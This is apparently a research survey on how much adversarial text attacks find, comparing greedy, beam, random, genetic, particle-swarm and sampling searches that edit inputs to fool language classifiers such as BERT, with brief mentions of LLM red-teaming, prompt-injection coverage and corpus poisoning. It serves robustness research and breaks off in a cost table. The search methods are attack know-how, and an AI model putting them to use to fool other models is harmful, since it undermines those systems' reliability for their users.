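# Coverage of adversarial text attacks: how much of what they are allowed to find do greedy and stochastic searches find?

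## What a text attack may change, and what coverage means

An adversarial text attack edits an input to a language-processing model, within set rules, until the model gets the input wrong. Researchers use these attacks to measure how robust a model is, and train models on the results to make them more robust. Both uses depend on how much an attack finds. The rules usually permit far more edited texts than anyone could run through a model, so an attack tries only a small selection. An attack's coverage is the share of the permitted adversarial examples that it finds. Coverage depends largely on the search, the part of the attack that chooses which edits to try. A greedy search makes whichever edit looks best at each step and does not go back, while a stochastic search chooses some of its candidates at random.

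Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign a text to one of a few classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the software library of that name, gives an example. A sentiment classifier based on the language model BERT rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive, with 99% confidence. When "Perfect" was changed to "Spotless", the classifier rated the sentence negative, with 100% confidence. The two sentences mean the same to a reader, so the classifier is wrong about the edited one, which makes it an adversarial example. The same idea applies to large language models that classify texts from an instruction alone. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) counts an edited sentence as adversarial when it keeps the original meaning and the language model misclassifies it.

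### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues build every attack in their library from a goal, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search.

The goal is a test on the model's output that determines whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong class, so the two goals are the same when there are only two classes. Attacks on other tasks have other goals. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on an English-to-German translation system that aimed to make "22°C" appear in the German. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in the English was enough.

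The transformation is the kind of edit the attack may make, such as swapping a word for a synonym, deleting a character or inserting a phrase. Word swaps are the most common. A thesaurus can supply the substitutes, but its synonyms are often for the wrong sense of the word. Substitutes can also come from a word embedding, which represents each word as a point in space and puts words that occur in similar contexts close together. A word's neighbours include its synonyms but also, as Roth and colleagues note, antonyms such as "fast" and "slow". Many attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" embeddings, which have been further processed to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. A language model can also generate words to fill a blank in the sentence. These fit the context better, but generating them takes more computation.

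Constraints are checks that an edited text must pass. They are necessary because text has no equivalent of the invisible pixel changes used to attack image classifiers. As Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two different sentences are never indistinguishable, so researchers have had to decide how much difference to tolerate. The paper sorts the constraints in use into four groups: the edited text should keep the meaning, stay grammatical, overlap with the original in its characters, or look unmodified to a reader. An attack may enforce any of these, in practice through automatic stand-ins such as a grammar checker, a part-of-speech match, a cap on the number of changed words, or a minimum similarity between numerical encodings of the two sentences.

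The search chooses which possible edits to try, in what order, and which to keep. TextFooler, an attack that appears throughout this literature, is an example of how the parts combine. Its goal is to make the model predict any wrong class. Its transformation swaps words for neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. Its constraints are a limit on the distance between the swapped words, a part-of-speech match and a minimum sentence similarity. Its search ranks the input's words by their importance to the model's prediction and replaces them in that order.

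The setting consists of the model under attack, the goal, the transformation and the constraints, which together determine what there is to find. The search can vary within a setting, and comparing how much two searches found makes sense only when both use the same setting.

### Allowed texts and eligible adversarial examples

Write x for an input, y for its true label and f for the model, and suppose the model starts out right, so that f(x) = y. Each constraint C₁, …, Cₘ is a yes-or-no test on the original and the edited text. The set of allowed texts, in the formulation of Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, is then

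S(x) = { x′ : the transformation can produce x′ from x, and Cⱼ(x, x′) holds for every j }.

The eligible adversarial examples are the allowed texts that the model gets wrong:

A(x) = { x′ in S(x) : f(x′) ≠ y }.

For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(x′) = t, where t is the class the attacker wants. The model is robust at x when A(x) is empty. Comparing f(x′) with y, the label of the original, assumes that y is still the correct label for every allowed text. Yoo and colleagues state this assumption, which is often false.

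Synonym substitution gives S(x) a simple shape. In *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on proving models robust, each word has a synonym set consisting of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The allowed texts are all the sentences one can form by keeping each word or replacing it with a member of its set. If each of W words has T substitutes, there are T + 1 options at every position, the options multiply, and leaving out the unedited sentence gives

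(T + 1)^W − 1

edited texts. A sentence of 20 words with 5 substitutes each has 6²⁰ − 1 of them, about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. A computer that ran the model on a thousand texts a second would need some 116,000 years to get through them.

Constraints can shrink this number greatly. A common one limits the share of words that an attack may replace. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, give one word in ten or one in five as the usual limits. With at most D replacements, the count is the sum of C(W, k) × Tᵏ for k from 1 to D, where C(W, k) is the number of ways to pick k words out of W. For the 20-word sentence, a limit of two words leaves 4,850 edited texts and a limit of four leaves about 3.2 million.

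The number of allowed texts ranges from a handful for some real inputs to an astronomical number for others. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports a median of 10³¹ possible edits per IMDB film review, with a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Ivgi and Berant estimated the size of S(x) for three datasets under their own, stricter rules. For SST-2, which consists of single sentences from film reviews, the estimate is about 28 texts. These sentences have about 9 words each, and fewer than 3 of those words have any permitted substitute. The estimate is 3.64 × 10²⁵ for questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and 2.27 × 10⁶⁴ for whole IMDB reviews, which average 242 words. These three estimates are close to what the formula gives when every replaceable word may change at once. However, Ivgi and Berant limit replacements to a tenth of the words, which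 would reduce the number for an average IMDB review to something like 10³⁷.

For short inputs, a researcher can run the model on every allowed text and report its exhaustive accuracy, the share of inputs on which it is never wrong, as *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) does. For a full-length review, nobody can list S(x), let alone A(x), so the model's true robustness can only be bounded. An attack gives an upper bound, because an input it fails to break may still be breakable. A mathematical certificate of the kind Jia and colleagues construct gives a lower bound, because it guarantees that no allowed text changes the answer, but the method may fail to certify an input on which the model is robust.

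### Input coverage and set coverage

Let F(x) be the set of eligible adversarial examples that an attack finds for the input x. We can compare F(x) with the set of all eligible adversarial examples for x in two natural ways.

Input coverage is the share of inputs with a non-empty A(x) for which F(x) is also non-empty. Set coverage is defined for a single input, as the size of F(x) divided by the size of A(x). An attack can reach 100% input coverage while its set coverage stays close to zero, because input coverage only requires finding one example per input.

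Papers on text attacks seldom report either. They report the attack success rate or robust accuracy, neither of which has A(x) in its denominator. Yoo and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model gets right and the attack fails to break.

Suppose a model classifies 100 inputs correctly, 60 of them have at least one eligible adversarial example, and an attack finds one for 45 of those 60.

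| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 45 of 100 attacked inputs | 45% |
| Input coverage | 45 of 60 breakable inputs | 75% |
| Measured robust accuracy | 55 of 100 inputs unbroken | 55% |
| True robust accuracy | 40 of 100 inputs unbreakable | 40% |

The attack missed 15 breakable inputs, which are wrongly included as robust in the measured robust accuracy. If the 100 inputs came from a test set of 110, and the model got the other 10 wrong before any attack, both robust accuracies would drop, to 50% and 36%, but the success rate and the input coverage would stay the same.

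The success rate is the share of inputs that are breakable at all (60% in the example) times the input coverage (75%). Since the breakable share cannot exceed 100%, input coverage is always at least as high as the success rate. An attack that succeeds on 95% of inputs therefore misses at most 5% of the breakable ones, but one that succeeds on 20% could have an input coverage anywhere from 20% to 100%.

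This matters most when the model changes. Suppose that after defensive training the same attack breaks only 15 of the 100 inputs, so measured robust accuracy rises from 55% to 85%. The training may have cut the number of breakable inputs from 60 to 20, with coverage still at 75%. Or there may still be 60 breakable inputs, with coverage down to 25%. True robust accuracy is 80% in the first case and 40%, the same as before the training, in the second. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about A(x) from outside the attack, or at least from a different attack. Ivgi and Berant provide some of this evidence by attacking each input with two different searches and calling it robust only if both fail. That gives a tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy, though an input that neither search breaks may still be breakable.

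Set coverage is tiny by design because search methods stop when they reach their goal, as Roth and colleagues describe. A typical attack therefore returns one adversarial example per input, however many exist. If the model is wrong on only one in a million of the 20-word sentence's 3.7 × 10¹⁵ edited texts, A(x) has about 3.7 billion members, and an attack that stops at the first finds one of them.

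Whether that is a fault depends on the use. One adversarial example is enough to prove that the model is not robust at that input. But training on one example out of several billion leaves out almost all the texts the model should resist, and whether it learns to resist the rest depends on how well it generalizes. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* that attacks supply far too few examples for training, given how fast the number of allowed texts grows with the length of the input.

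### Which edits should count

Since A(x) is a subset of S(x), a coverage figure applies only to the constraints under which it was measured. Loosening a constraint adds texts to S(x), which may add texts to A(x) but never removes any. More inputs become breakable, and the success rate tends to rise even if the search is no better. Coverage, however, may fall. If looser rules raised the number of breakable inputs in the example from 60 to 90, and the attack broke 60 of them, its success rate would rise from 45% to 60% while its input coverage fell from 75% to 67%.

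In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples*, Morris and colleagues measured how much constraints affect an attack's success rate. They kept TextFooler's search process, raised the required similarity between words and between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%, which is reason enough to distrust any comparison of searches that ran under different constraints. The drop does not directly measure a change in coverage, because the success rate combines two effects of stricter constraints. They leave fewer inputs with any eligible example, and they also rule out some of the intermediate edits through which the search could have reached the remaining examples.

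The rules were tightened because many of the "adversarial examples" in circulation did not show the model making a mistake. An edit can change the true label. Ivgi and Berant looked through texts that TextFooler's rules allow and found one in which "compelling" had become "unconvincing", so that a favourable sentence now read "it proves quite unconvincing as an intense, brooding character study". A classifier that calls this negative is right, so counting the text as a success overstates how well the attack works. Training on it does more harm, because adversarial training gives the edited text the original's label and so teaches the model to call an unfavourable sentence favourable.

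How common such texts are depends on the attack. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran nine word-based attacks on sentiment classifiers and asked 378 people to judge the results. Participants gave the adversarial texts their original label 71.86% of the time, compared with 88.78% for unedited texts. The edits therefore account for roughly 17 of the 28 points of disagreement, and the rest is ordinary disagreement between readers and the dataset. Texts from TextFooler kept their label in 85.9% of judgments, which is not statistically different from unedited text. Texts from BAE and CLARE, two attacks that take their substitutes from a language model, kept it in 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A language model can suggest a word that fits the sentence but reverses its meaning, since "dull" fits the blank in "a ___ film" as well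 as "gripping" does.

TextFooler does worse at the stricter task of preserving meaning. Morris and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether its edits preserved the meaning of a passage, and the average rating was 3.28, below the 4 that they propose as a minimum. The two findings are compatible, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be plainly positive. Conversely, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label in a task that sorts passages into modern and early modern English. An edit's eligibility depends on the label, because the label determines whether the model is wrong. A setting may also require edits to preserve meaning or keep a natural style, but it doesn't have to.

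Ivgi and Berant responded with narrower rules. A substitute must keep the part of speech, must not raise the text's perplexity (a language model's measure of how unexpected the wording is) by more than 25%, and must pass a sentence-similarity check. They then had 25 graduate students label original texts, randomly edited texts and texts that their own search had produced. On IMDB reviews, the students correctly labelled 98% of both the originals and the random edits, and 96% of the search's texts. On the Wikipedia questions, they correctly labelled 89% of the originals, 91.5% of the random edits and 83.5% of the search's texts. The samples were small, at 50 to 100 inputs per dataset, and the higher score on randomly edited questions than on untouched ones can only be noise. Still, the students were least accurate on the search's texts in all three datasets, as one would expect. A search selects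 texts that move the model away from the original label, and changing the meaning is a good way to do that. So even when nearly all of S(x) keeps its label, the texts that an attack returns can keep it noticeably less often.

Label changes therefore distort coverage by adding texts to A(x) that do not belong there, which inflates the denominator, and by adding them to F(x), which inflates the numerator. Discarding the invalid finds afterwards only partly fixes this, because an attack that stopped at an invalid text might have found a valid one for the same input a few queries later. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes a "real" attack success rate that is meant to account for the quality of an attack's examples, but no such correction has become standard for coverage.

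### Other meanings of the word

The literature has no single definition of coverage. Si and colleagues use the term for how much of the attack's search space the training examples cover, so they compare against S(x), the allowed texts, rather than A(x). This coverage cannot be computed by counting texts, because their method also fills the space with blends of the numerical representations of two training texts, and these blends correspond to no actual sentence. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses "cover" geometrically, for how widely an attack's examples spread through a model's internal representation space. On one set of positive film reviews, TextFooler's examples were 71.7% more dispersed than those of DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words. Such dispersion shows that one attack reaches regions another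 does not, but it does not measure what both have missed.

In red-teaming, which means searching for prompts that make a language model misbehave, "coverage" usually refers to categories. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides threats into six categories, including data exfiltration and inappropriate tool use. A category is covered once a prompt scores above a threshold in it, and coverage is the share of the six categories covered. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. It defines coverage as the share of known techniques that yield at least one successful injection, at three levels of detail: 6 classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

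Category coverage and set coverage can differ greatly. On the measure of Wei and colleagues, six prompts, one from each category, can earn a perfect score while leaving nearly every harmful prompt undiscovered, and a thousand variations on one trick score only a sixth. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to set coverage when it describes an ideal method as one that finds all the prompts that elicit an unwanted response. Red-teamers can't measure how close they come to that ideal, because free-form prompts have no fixed list of permitted edits and so no S(x) to count. They can calculate category coverage because the number of categories is known.

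## How greedy and stochastic searches look for adversarial examples

A search must run the model on a text before reporting it as an adversarial example, so coverage depends on which allowed texts the search tries. It can try only a few, so it needs a sign of progress before the model's answer changes. Nearly all text attacks use the probability the model gives the true label. If an edit lowers this probability from 0.90 to 0.60, the search treats the edit as a step towards an adversarial example. Ivgi and Berant point out that this probability is often a poor guide to how near an adversarial example is. Its unreliability accounts for many of the misses described below.

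### An example with eight edited texts

Suppose a sentence has two replaceable words, a and b. The first can become a1 or a2 and the second b1 or b2, so there are (2 + 1)² − 1 = 8 edited texts. The model has two classes, so its answer flips when the probability of the true label falls below 0.5. The table gives that probability for every combination.

| | b unchanged | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
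| a unchanged | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| a1 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| a2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The eligible adversarial examples are a2b1 and a2b2. Greedy search first tries the four single edits and keeps the best, a1, at 0.60. It then tries both substitutes for the other word, scoring 0.58 for a1b1 and 0.55 for a1b2. It keeps a1b2, has no words left to change, and fails. The search makes six queries, not counting the one on the original sentence, and tries every eligible text except a2b1 and a2b2.

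The search fails because the edits interact. On its own, a2 lowers the probability less than a1 does, but its effect is much larger once b has changed too. If every edit lowered the probability by a fixed amount regardless of the others, the best single edits would also make the best pair. The failure also depends on the rule that no word may change twice, which Yoo and colleagues apply to every search in their benchmark. Without that rule, greedy search could go from a1b2 to a2b2 and succeed on its seventh query. Ivgi and Berant show the same kind of failure in a diagram that uses a film review. The best first edit leaves the true label's probability at 0.6, but the adversarial texts, at 0.4 and 0.45, can be reached only through the second-best edit, which leaves it at 0.65.

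### Greedy search on longer texts

For a text of W words with T substitutes each, the first step of greedy search takes W × T queries, the next takes (W − 1) × T, and so on. If the search has to change every word, the total is T × W(W + 1)/2, which grows as W²T. For the 20-word sentence with 5 substitutes per word from the previous section, that is 1,050 queries, compared with 3.7 × 10¹⁵ allowed texts.

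Greedy search spreads those queries unevenly. It first tries all 100 single-word edits, so it always finds a one-word adversarial example if one exists. Every text it tries after that includes the single edit that looked best. It tries only 95 of the 4,750 two-word edits (2%) and 90 of the 142,500 three-word edits (0.06%). It can therefore find an adversarial example that needs two or three edits only if that example includes the first edit it chose.

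### Word importance ranking

Greedy search spends most of its queries retesting words that make little difference. Word importance ranking instead settles the order of the words once, at the start. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, deletes each word in turn and measures the effect. Writing F_y for the probability of the true label y, the importance of a word w is

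I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w)

as long as the model still gives the right answer without w. If the deletion changes the answer to some other class z, the increase in the probability of z is added to the score.

The attack drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking and goes through the rest from most to least important. For each word, it takes up to 50 candidate substitutes and runs the model on those that meet the attack's constraints. If any substitute changes the model's answer, the attack returns the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Otherwise it keeps the substitute that lowers the true label's probability most, if any does, and moves to the next word, never returning to an earlier one.

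Ranking takes W queries and substitution at most W × T, so the maximum number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. In attacks on BERT, Jin and colleagues measured an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words.

The attack makes this saving by leaving many single-word edits untested. Once it has replaced the top-ranked word, it tries every later substitute only in combination with that replacement. If the first word has a useful substitute, the attack tests just 5 of the 100 single-word edits in the 20-word sentence. It can therefore fail on an input where changing one word would fool the model, whereas full greedy search would succeed. It also never changes stop words.

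The order in which a search edits the words also matters. In the eight-text example, starting with a leads to a1, then a1b2, and failure, while starting with b leads to b1, then a2b1, and success. Judged by single edits, a is clearly the more important word, so an attack that edits the most important word first fails here. An attack that orders the words at random would succeed half the time.

Yoo and colleagues describe several other ways to rank words. One replaces each word with an "unknown word" token instead of deleting it, which also takes W queries. Both methods measure how much the model relies on the original word, not how much damage a substitute can do. A ranking called PWWS corrects for this by multiplying the unknown-token score by the largest gain from any substitute for the word, but finding these gains takes up to W × T further queries. An attacker with access to the model's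 internals can instead rank words by the size of the gradient, the rate at which the model's error changes with its input. A single backward pass gives the gradient for every word.

Some attacks fix the positions as well as the order. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes two of them. Greedy Attack masks each of the W words once, picks the k positions with the largest effect, and then chooses a replacement for each from a fixed list of T words. This takes W + kT queries. A 20-word sentence has 15,504 possible sets of five positions, and the attack tries replacements in only one of them. Gumbel Attack learns from a collection of texts which positions and replacements tend to work. It samples randomly during training, but to attack a new text it takes the top-ranked positions and the top-ranked word for each, so it can produce only one edited text per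 input for a given k.

### HotFlip's gradient estimate

When the attacker can see inside the model, gradients can also help choose the substitutes. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, do this for single characters and then for words. The model receives each token, meaning a character or word, as a list of numbers with a 1 for the token present and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Swapping token a for token b at position i turns one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. If J is the model's loss, a measure of its error, the estimated effect of the swap is

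∂J/∂xᵢ(b) − ∂J/∂xᵢ(a),

where xᵢ(a) and xᵢ(b) are those two entries. One forward and one backward pass supply these derivatives for every position and every token, so HotFlip can rank all possible swaps at once. A search that makes r changes and keeps b candidates at each step takes about b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring every swap exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary.

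The estimate is unreliable because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a much larger one. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), a paper on planting texts in a search system's collection, compared the estimated ranking of swaps with their true ranking. The best swap ranked first by gradient only 9% of the time, and in the top ten 58% of the time. Many attacks therefore use the gradient to shortlist swaps and then run the model on each one, but they still miss any good swap that the gradient ranks too low. The same paper found that HotFlip, when it picks one position at a time at random, can get stuck testing the same candidates if no shortlisted swap at any position improves the text.

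Gradients can also be deliberately made misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) altered sentiment classifiers so that their gradients pointed to unimportant words. In one version, HotFlip usually wasted its first swap on the first word of the text, so it needed two swaps to break about as many inputs as it had broken with one on the original model (31.7%). In another version, it went through the stop words before trying the words that mattered. The adversarial examples still existed, but the search reached them later, so an attack with a tight limit on edits would have missed some of them.

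A recent attack adds randomness to this procedure. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) selects a fixed fraction of a text's positions at random, uses the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each, and evaluates the shortlisted tokens exactly before choosing one. Repeated runs can select different positions, but the attack always chooses tokens greedily and only from the shortlist.

### Beam search and best-first search

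Beam search keeps the best b candidates at each step instead of one, and expands all of them. In the eight-text example, a beam of two keeps a1 and a2 after the first step, tries the four double edits, and finds both adversarial texts, but only by querying all eight edited texts. On longer inputs, it covers a much smaller share. For the 20-word sentence, a beam of eight tries at most 760 of the 4,750 two-word edits, or 16%, and can use up to 7,700 queries in total. The number of queries grows with bW²T.

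Beam search misses an adversarial example when every path to it goes through a text that ranks below the best b. The b candidates may also be less varied than their number suggests. If one edit is much more effective than the rest, all the candidates may contain it after a few steps, so the search again explores around a single early choice.

Versions that need fewer queries combine a beam with word importance ranking. *BeamAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and Wu, 2023) goes through the words in order of importance and, at each word, keeps the ten best texts from the new candidates and the previous beam. Because a text can stay in the beam unedited, the search can skip a word whose substitutes do not help. On film reviews, BeamAttack averaged 650 queries, compared with 114 for TextFooler and 5,125 for a particle swarm attack, though these attacks did not all choose from the same substitutes.

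Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) extend the method in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. Their version can also delete a word, and it keeps searching until it has found a chosen number of adversarial texts, then returns the one closest in meaning to the original. They also try ranking words with LIME, a method that runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the results. They cut the number of copies from 5,000 to 500, but the ranking alone still takes more queries than a whole TextFooler attack on a short review. In one task, rumour detection with BERT, their attack used about twice as many queries as a genetic algorithm.

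Best-first search, which Ivgi and Berant adapted to text attacks, can return to texts it passed over earlier. It keeps a list of every text it has scored but not yet expanded. At each step, it expands the listed text with the lowest true-label probability by scoring all the texts one edit away and adding them to the list. In the eight-text example, it expands a1 first, as greedy search does, and finds two texts with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.55. Neither can be edited further, so it returns to a2, which scored 0.75, and finds both adversarial texts with its seventh and eighth queries.

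Expanding a text normally takes one query for each substitute of each word. Ivgi and Berant first mask each word to estimate which position is worth changing, then try substitutes only at that position. With n replaceable words and K substitutes each, this takes about n + K queries instead of n × K, or 25 instead of 100 for the 20-word sentence. The other positions stay on the list, so the search can return to them later.

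With unlimited queries, best-first search would eventually try every allowed text it can reach through allowed edits. Ivgi and Berant stop it after 1,000 queries in training and 2,000 in evaluation. Within such a budget, the search misses a text if the path to it begins with an edit that looks poor, because it keeps putting more promising texts ahead of the result of that edit on its list.

### Random sampling

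The simplest stochastic search draws allowed texts at random and runs the model on each, without using the scores to choose the next text. Two of the eight texts in the example are adversarial, so six draws with replacement find at least one with probability 1 − 0.75⁶ = 0.82. Greedy search also uses six queries in the example, but it always fails. Ten draws find at least one adversarial text with probability 0.94 and both with probability 0.53, so input coverage rises much faster than set coverage. Without replacement, six draws find at least one with probability 0.96, and eight always find both. On a long text, repeats are so rare that drawing with or without replacement gives practically the same results.

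Uniform sampling gives every allowed text the same chance of being drawn, so it can't get stuck at a local optimum. But it is likely to miss adversarial texts if they are very rare. If one allowed text in a million is adversarial, 1,000 draws have about a one in a thousand chance of finding any.

Random sampling also hardly ever tries a lightly edited text. In the 20-word sentence, each word stays unchanged in only one draw out of six, so a typical draw changes 16 or 17 words. With a limit of four changes, most draws still use all four, because 95% of the 3.2 million allowed texts have exactly four changes. Only 100 have a single change. Greedy search tries those 100 first, so the two methods miss almost opposite kinds of text.

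Ivgi and Berant use random sampling in two ways. In the first, they run the model on a fixed number of sampled texts and return the one for which the model assigns the lowest probability to the true label. In the second, they add a few sampled texts to the training data without running the model on them.

In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) test several methods that lie between random and greedy search. One goes through the words once in random order, tries a random substitute for each, and keeps it only if it makes the true label less likely. This combines random proposals with a greedy rule for keeping them, and an attack takes at most W queries. In the eight-text example, the method succeeds whenever it draws a2, which is half the time, and it needs only two queries. It cannot find an adversarial text if reaching it requires first making the true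 label more likely.

Another version goes through the sentence repeatedly until the answer changes or it reaches a limit. For this version, Berger and colleagues had to lift the ban on changing a word twice, so it can make changes that the others cannot. They also try always using the nearest permitted substitute for each word, or always the farthest. Choosing a substitute this way takes no queries, but it leaves each word only one possible replacement. For the 20-word sentence, this reduces the number of texts the search can reach from 3.7 × 10¹⁵ to about a million.

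### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

A genetic algorithm works on a population of edited texts and combines the better ones. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that starts with 60 copies of the original text and makes one edit to each. For each edit, the attack picks a word at random, finds its eight nearest neighbours in the embedding, keeps the four that fit best according to a language model, and inserts whichever of these raises the probability of the wrong label most. If no text in the population fools the model, the attack carries the best one into the next generation unchanged and fills the other places with offspring. To make each child, it picks two parents at random, favouring those closest to fooling the model, takes each word from one parent or the other with equal chance, and makes one more edit.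 The attack stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded.

The algorithm picks the word to edit at random but chooses its substitute greedily. In the eight-text example, an edit to the original sentence always turns a into a1 or b into b1, so a2 cannot appear in the first generation, however large the population. It appears later, when the algorithm edits the first word of a text that already contains b1, because a2 is the better choice there. The randomness lets the algorithm escape the trap by sometimes starting with the less promising word. If a substitute is not the best of the four in any text the algorithm edits, the algorithm never tries it.

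Alzantot and colleagues pick words at random, in proportion to how many close neighbours they have, so a word with a single synonym rarely changes, even if that synonym would fool the model. The version in Morris and colleagues' library also forbids changing a word twice and caps the share of changed words at 20%. Each offspring takes up to T queries, so the total for g generations of p texts grows with g × p × T and does not depend on the length of the text.

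Particle swarm optimisation also uses a population, but each member stores the best text it has found so far. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) start with 60 copies of the input, each with one random substitution. In every round, a member may copy some words from its own best text and then some from the best text that any member has found. Each word has a "velocity" that sets its probability of changing. Early on, members are more likely to copy from their own bests, which spreads the search out. In later rounds, they become more likely to copy from the overall best, so the swarm gathers around it.

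Moving only recombines substitutions that some member already has. New ones come from mutation, which happens with probability

max(0, 1 − 2 × share of words changed).

A member with a quarter of its words changed mutates half the time, and one with half its words changed never does. Texts with many edits can therefore arise only by copying, so most combinations of many substitutions are unlikely. Late in the search, texts that differ greatly from the best one found so far are also unlikely. In the implementation by Yoo and colleagues, each mutation generates every possible one-word change and then samples one, so the amount of computation grows with g × p × W × T.

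### Metropolis-Hastings and Gibbs sampling

Metropolis-Hastings sampling wanders through the allowed texts by random steps, and sometimes accepts a step that makes things worse. The attacker chooses a target π(x), a score that is higher for more desirable texts. From the current text x, the method proposes a new text x′ with probability g(x′ | x) and accepts it with probability

α = min{ 1, [π(x′) g(x | x′)] / [π(x) g(x′ | x)] }.

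If the search rejects the proposal, it stays at x. The two g terms correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. With this rule, a long enough run visits each text in proportion to π, provided the proposals can reach every text.

*Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) sets π to the probability of the sentence under a language model times the probability that the attacked model gives to a wrong label, so the sampler should favour texts that are both fluent and misleading. In the eight-text example, if all texts are equally fluent and proposals are equally likely in both directions, the acceptance rule depends only on the probability of the wrong label, which is 0.40 for a1 and 0.25 for a2. The sampler accepts a proposed move from a1 to a2 with probability 0.25/0.40, or 62.5%, even though the move lowers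 the probability of the wrong label. From a2, any change to b succeeds.

The attack by Zhang and colleagues goes through the sentence word by word and may replace, insert or delete a word at each position. To replace a word, it uses a language model to select 30 candidates and runs the attacked model on each. It makes at most 200 proposals, or about 6,000 queries, and stops as soon as the label changes. It therefore returns the first adversarial example it finds, which tends to be close to the starting text. The theory of how often the sampler visits each text in the long run is of little use for predicting which example that will be. The attack cannot choose a word outside the 30 candidates for a given context, and it is unlikely to reach disfluent texts.

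The sampler also isn't required to preserve meaning, so it can reach texts that a synonym attack rules out. Some of these texts have a different correct label from the original. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the attack changed "a device near his mouth" to "a device near his car", and the sentence no longer followed.

Gibbs sampling is a special case in which the method redraws one word at a time from its distribution under π, given the other words. The proposal and target probabilities then cancel in the formula, so α is always 1 and the method accepts every proposal. If the sampler redraws a in the unedited example sentence, the original word, a1 and a2 have weights 0.10, 0.40 and 0.25, so it picks a2 with probability 0.25/0.75 = 1/3.

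Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni (2020) use a sampler of this kind in *Rewriting Meaningful Sentences via Conditional BERT Sampling*. The sampler masks a random position, draws a new word that fits the context and keeps the overall meaning close to the original, and always accepts it. These draws do not use the attacked model. To make errors more likely, the attack uses a language model trained on texts from the other classes. One rewrite turns "Turkey is put on track for EU membership" into "EU puts Turkey on track for full membership". An attack that replaces words with synonyms could not produce this, since "EU" is not a synonym of "Turkey", so the sampler works in a different setting from the synonym attacks.

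Redrawing one word at a time makes some texts hard to reach even when they score well. In "I am", each word almost determines the other, so a sampler that masks "I" will nearly always put "I" back. Xu, Ramirez and Veeramachaneni's sampler can avoid this by redrawing neighbouring words together. A later attack, in *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021), rewrites three consecutive words at once. The paper argues that standard attacks miss edits that have no immediate effect but fool the model in combination with others, such as a2 in the example.

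R&R rates each text on fluency, similarity and how close it is to fooling the model. It always accepts a rewrite that improves the rating, and accepts a worse one with probability e^(new rating − old rating). This resembles the Metropolis-Hastings rule but leaves out the correction for uneven proposals. The attack runs 50 copies of the text for up to 200 rewrites each. Every ten rewrites, it takes each copy that already fools the model and, working from right to left through the text, undoes each edit that the misclassification does not need. This greedy step can reduce several different adversarial examples to the same lightly edited one, which lowers set coverage.

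Sampling is also useful when the attacker can see only the model's answer and not its probabilities, because a greedy search then has no score to follow until the answer changes. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first replaces random words until the model gets the text wrong, then restores as many original words as possible. It then proposes random synonym changes and accepts or rejects each one before querying the model, based on fluency, similarity to the original, and how often changes at that position have led to errors so far.

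Guo and colleagues criticise greedy attacks for fixing one position after another, which rules out combinations that might have worked. Their own attack can revisit a position, but only if that position was changed in its starting text. If the starting text changes 6 of the 20 words in the earlier sentence, the attack can reach fewer than 47,000 texts, however long it runs. Guo and colleagues accept this restriction because the full set of texts would be too large to explore. A different random start would let the attack reach different texts.

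### What the searches cost

The table applies the cost formulas to the 20-word sentence with 5 substitutes per word. The counts assume that the search never succeeds early.

| Search | Queries grow with | 20 words, 5 substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One random pass | W | 20 |
| Word importance ranking by deletion | W × T | 120 |
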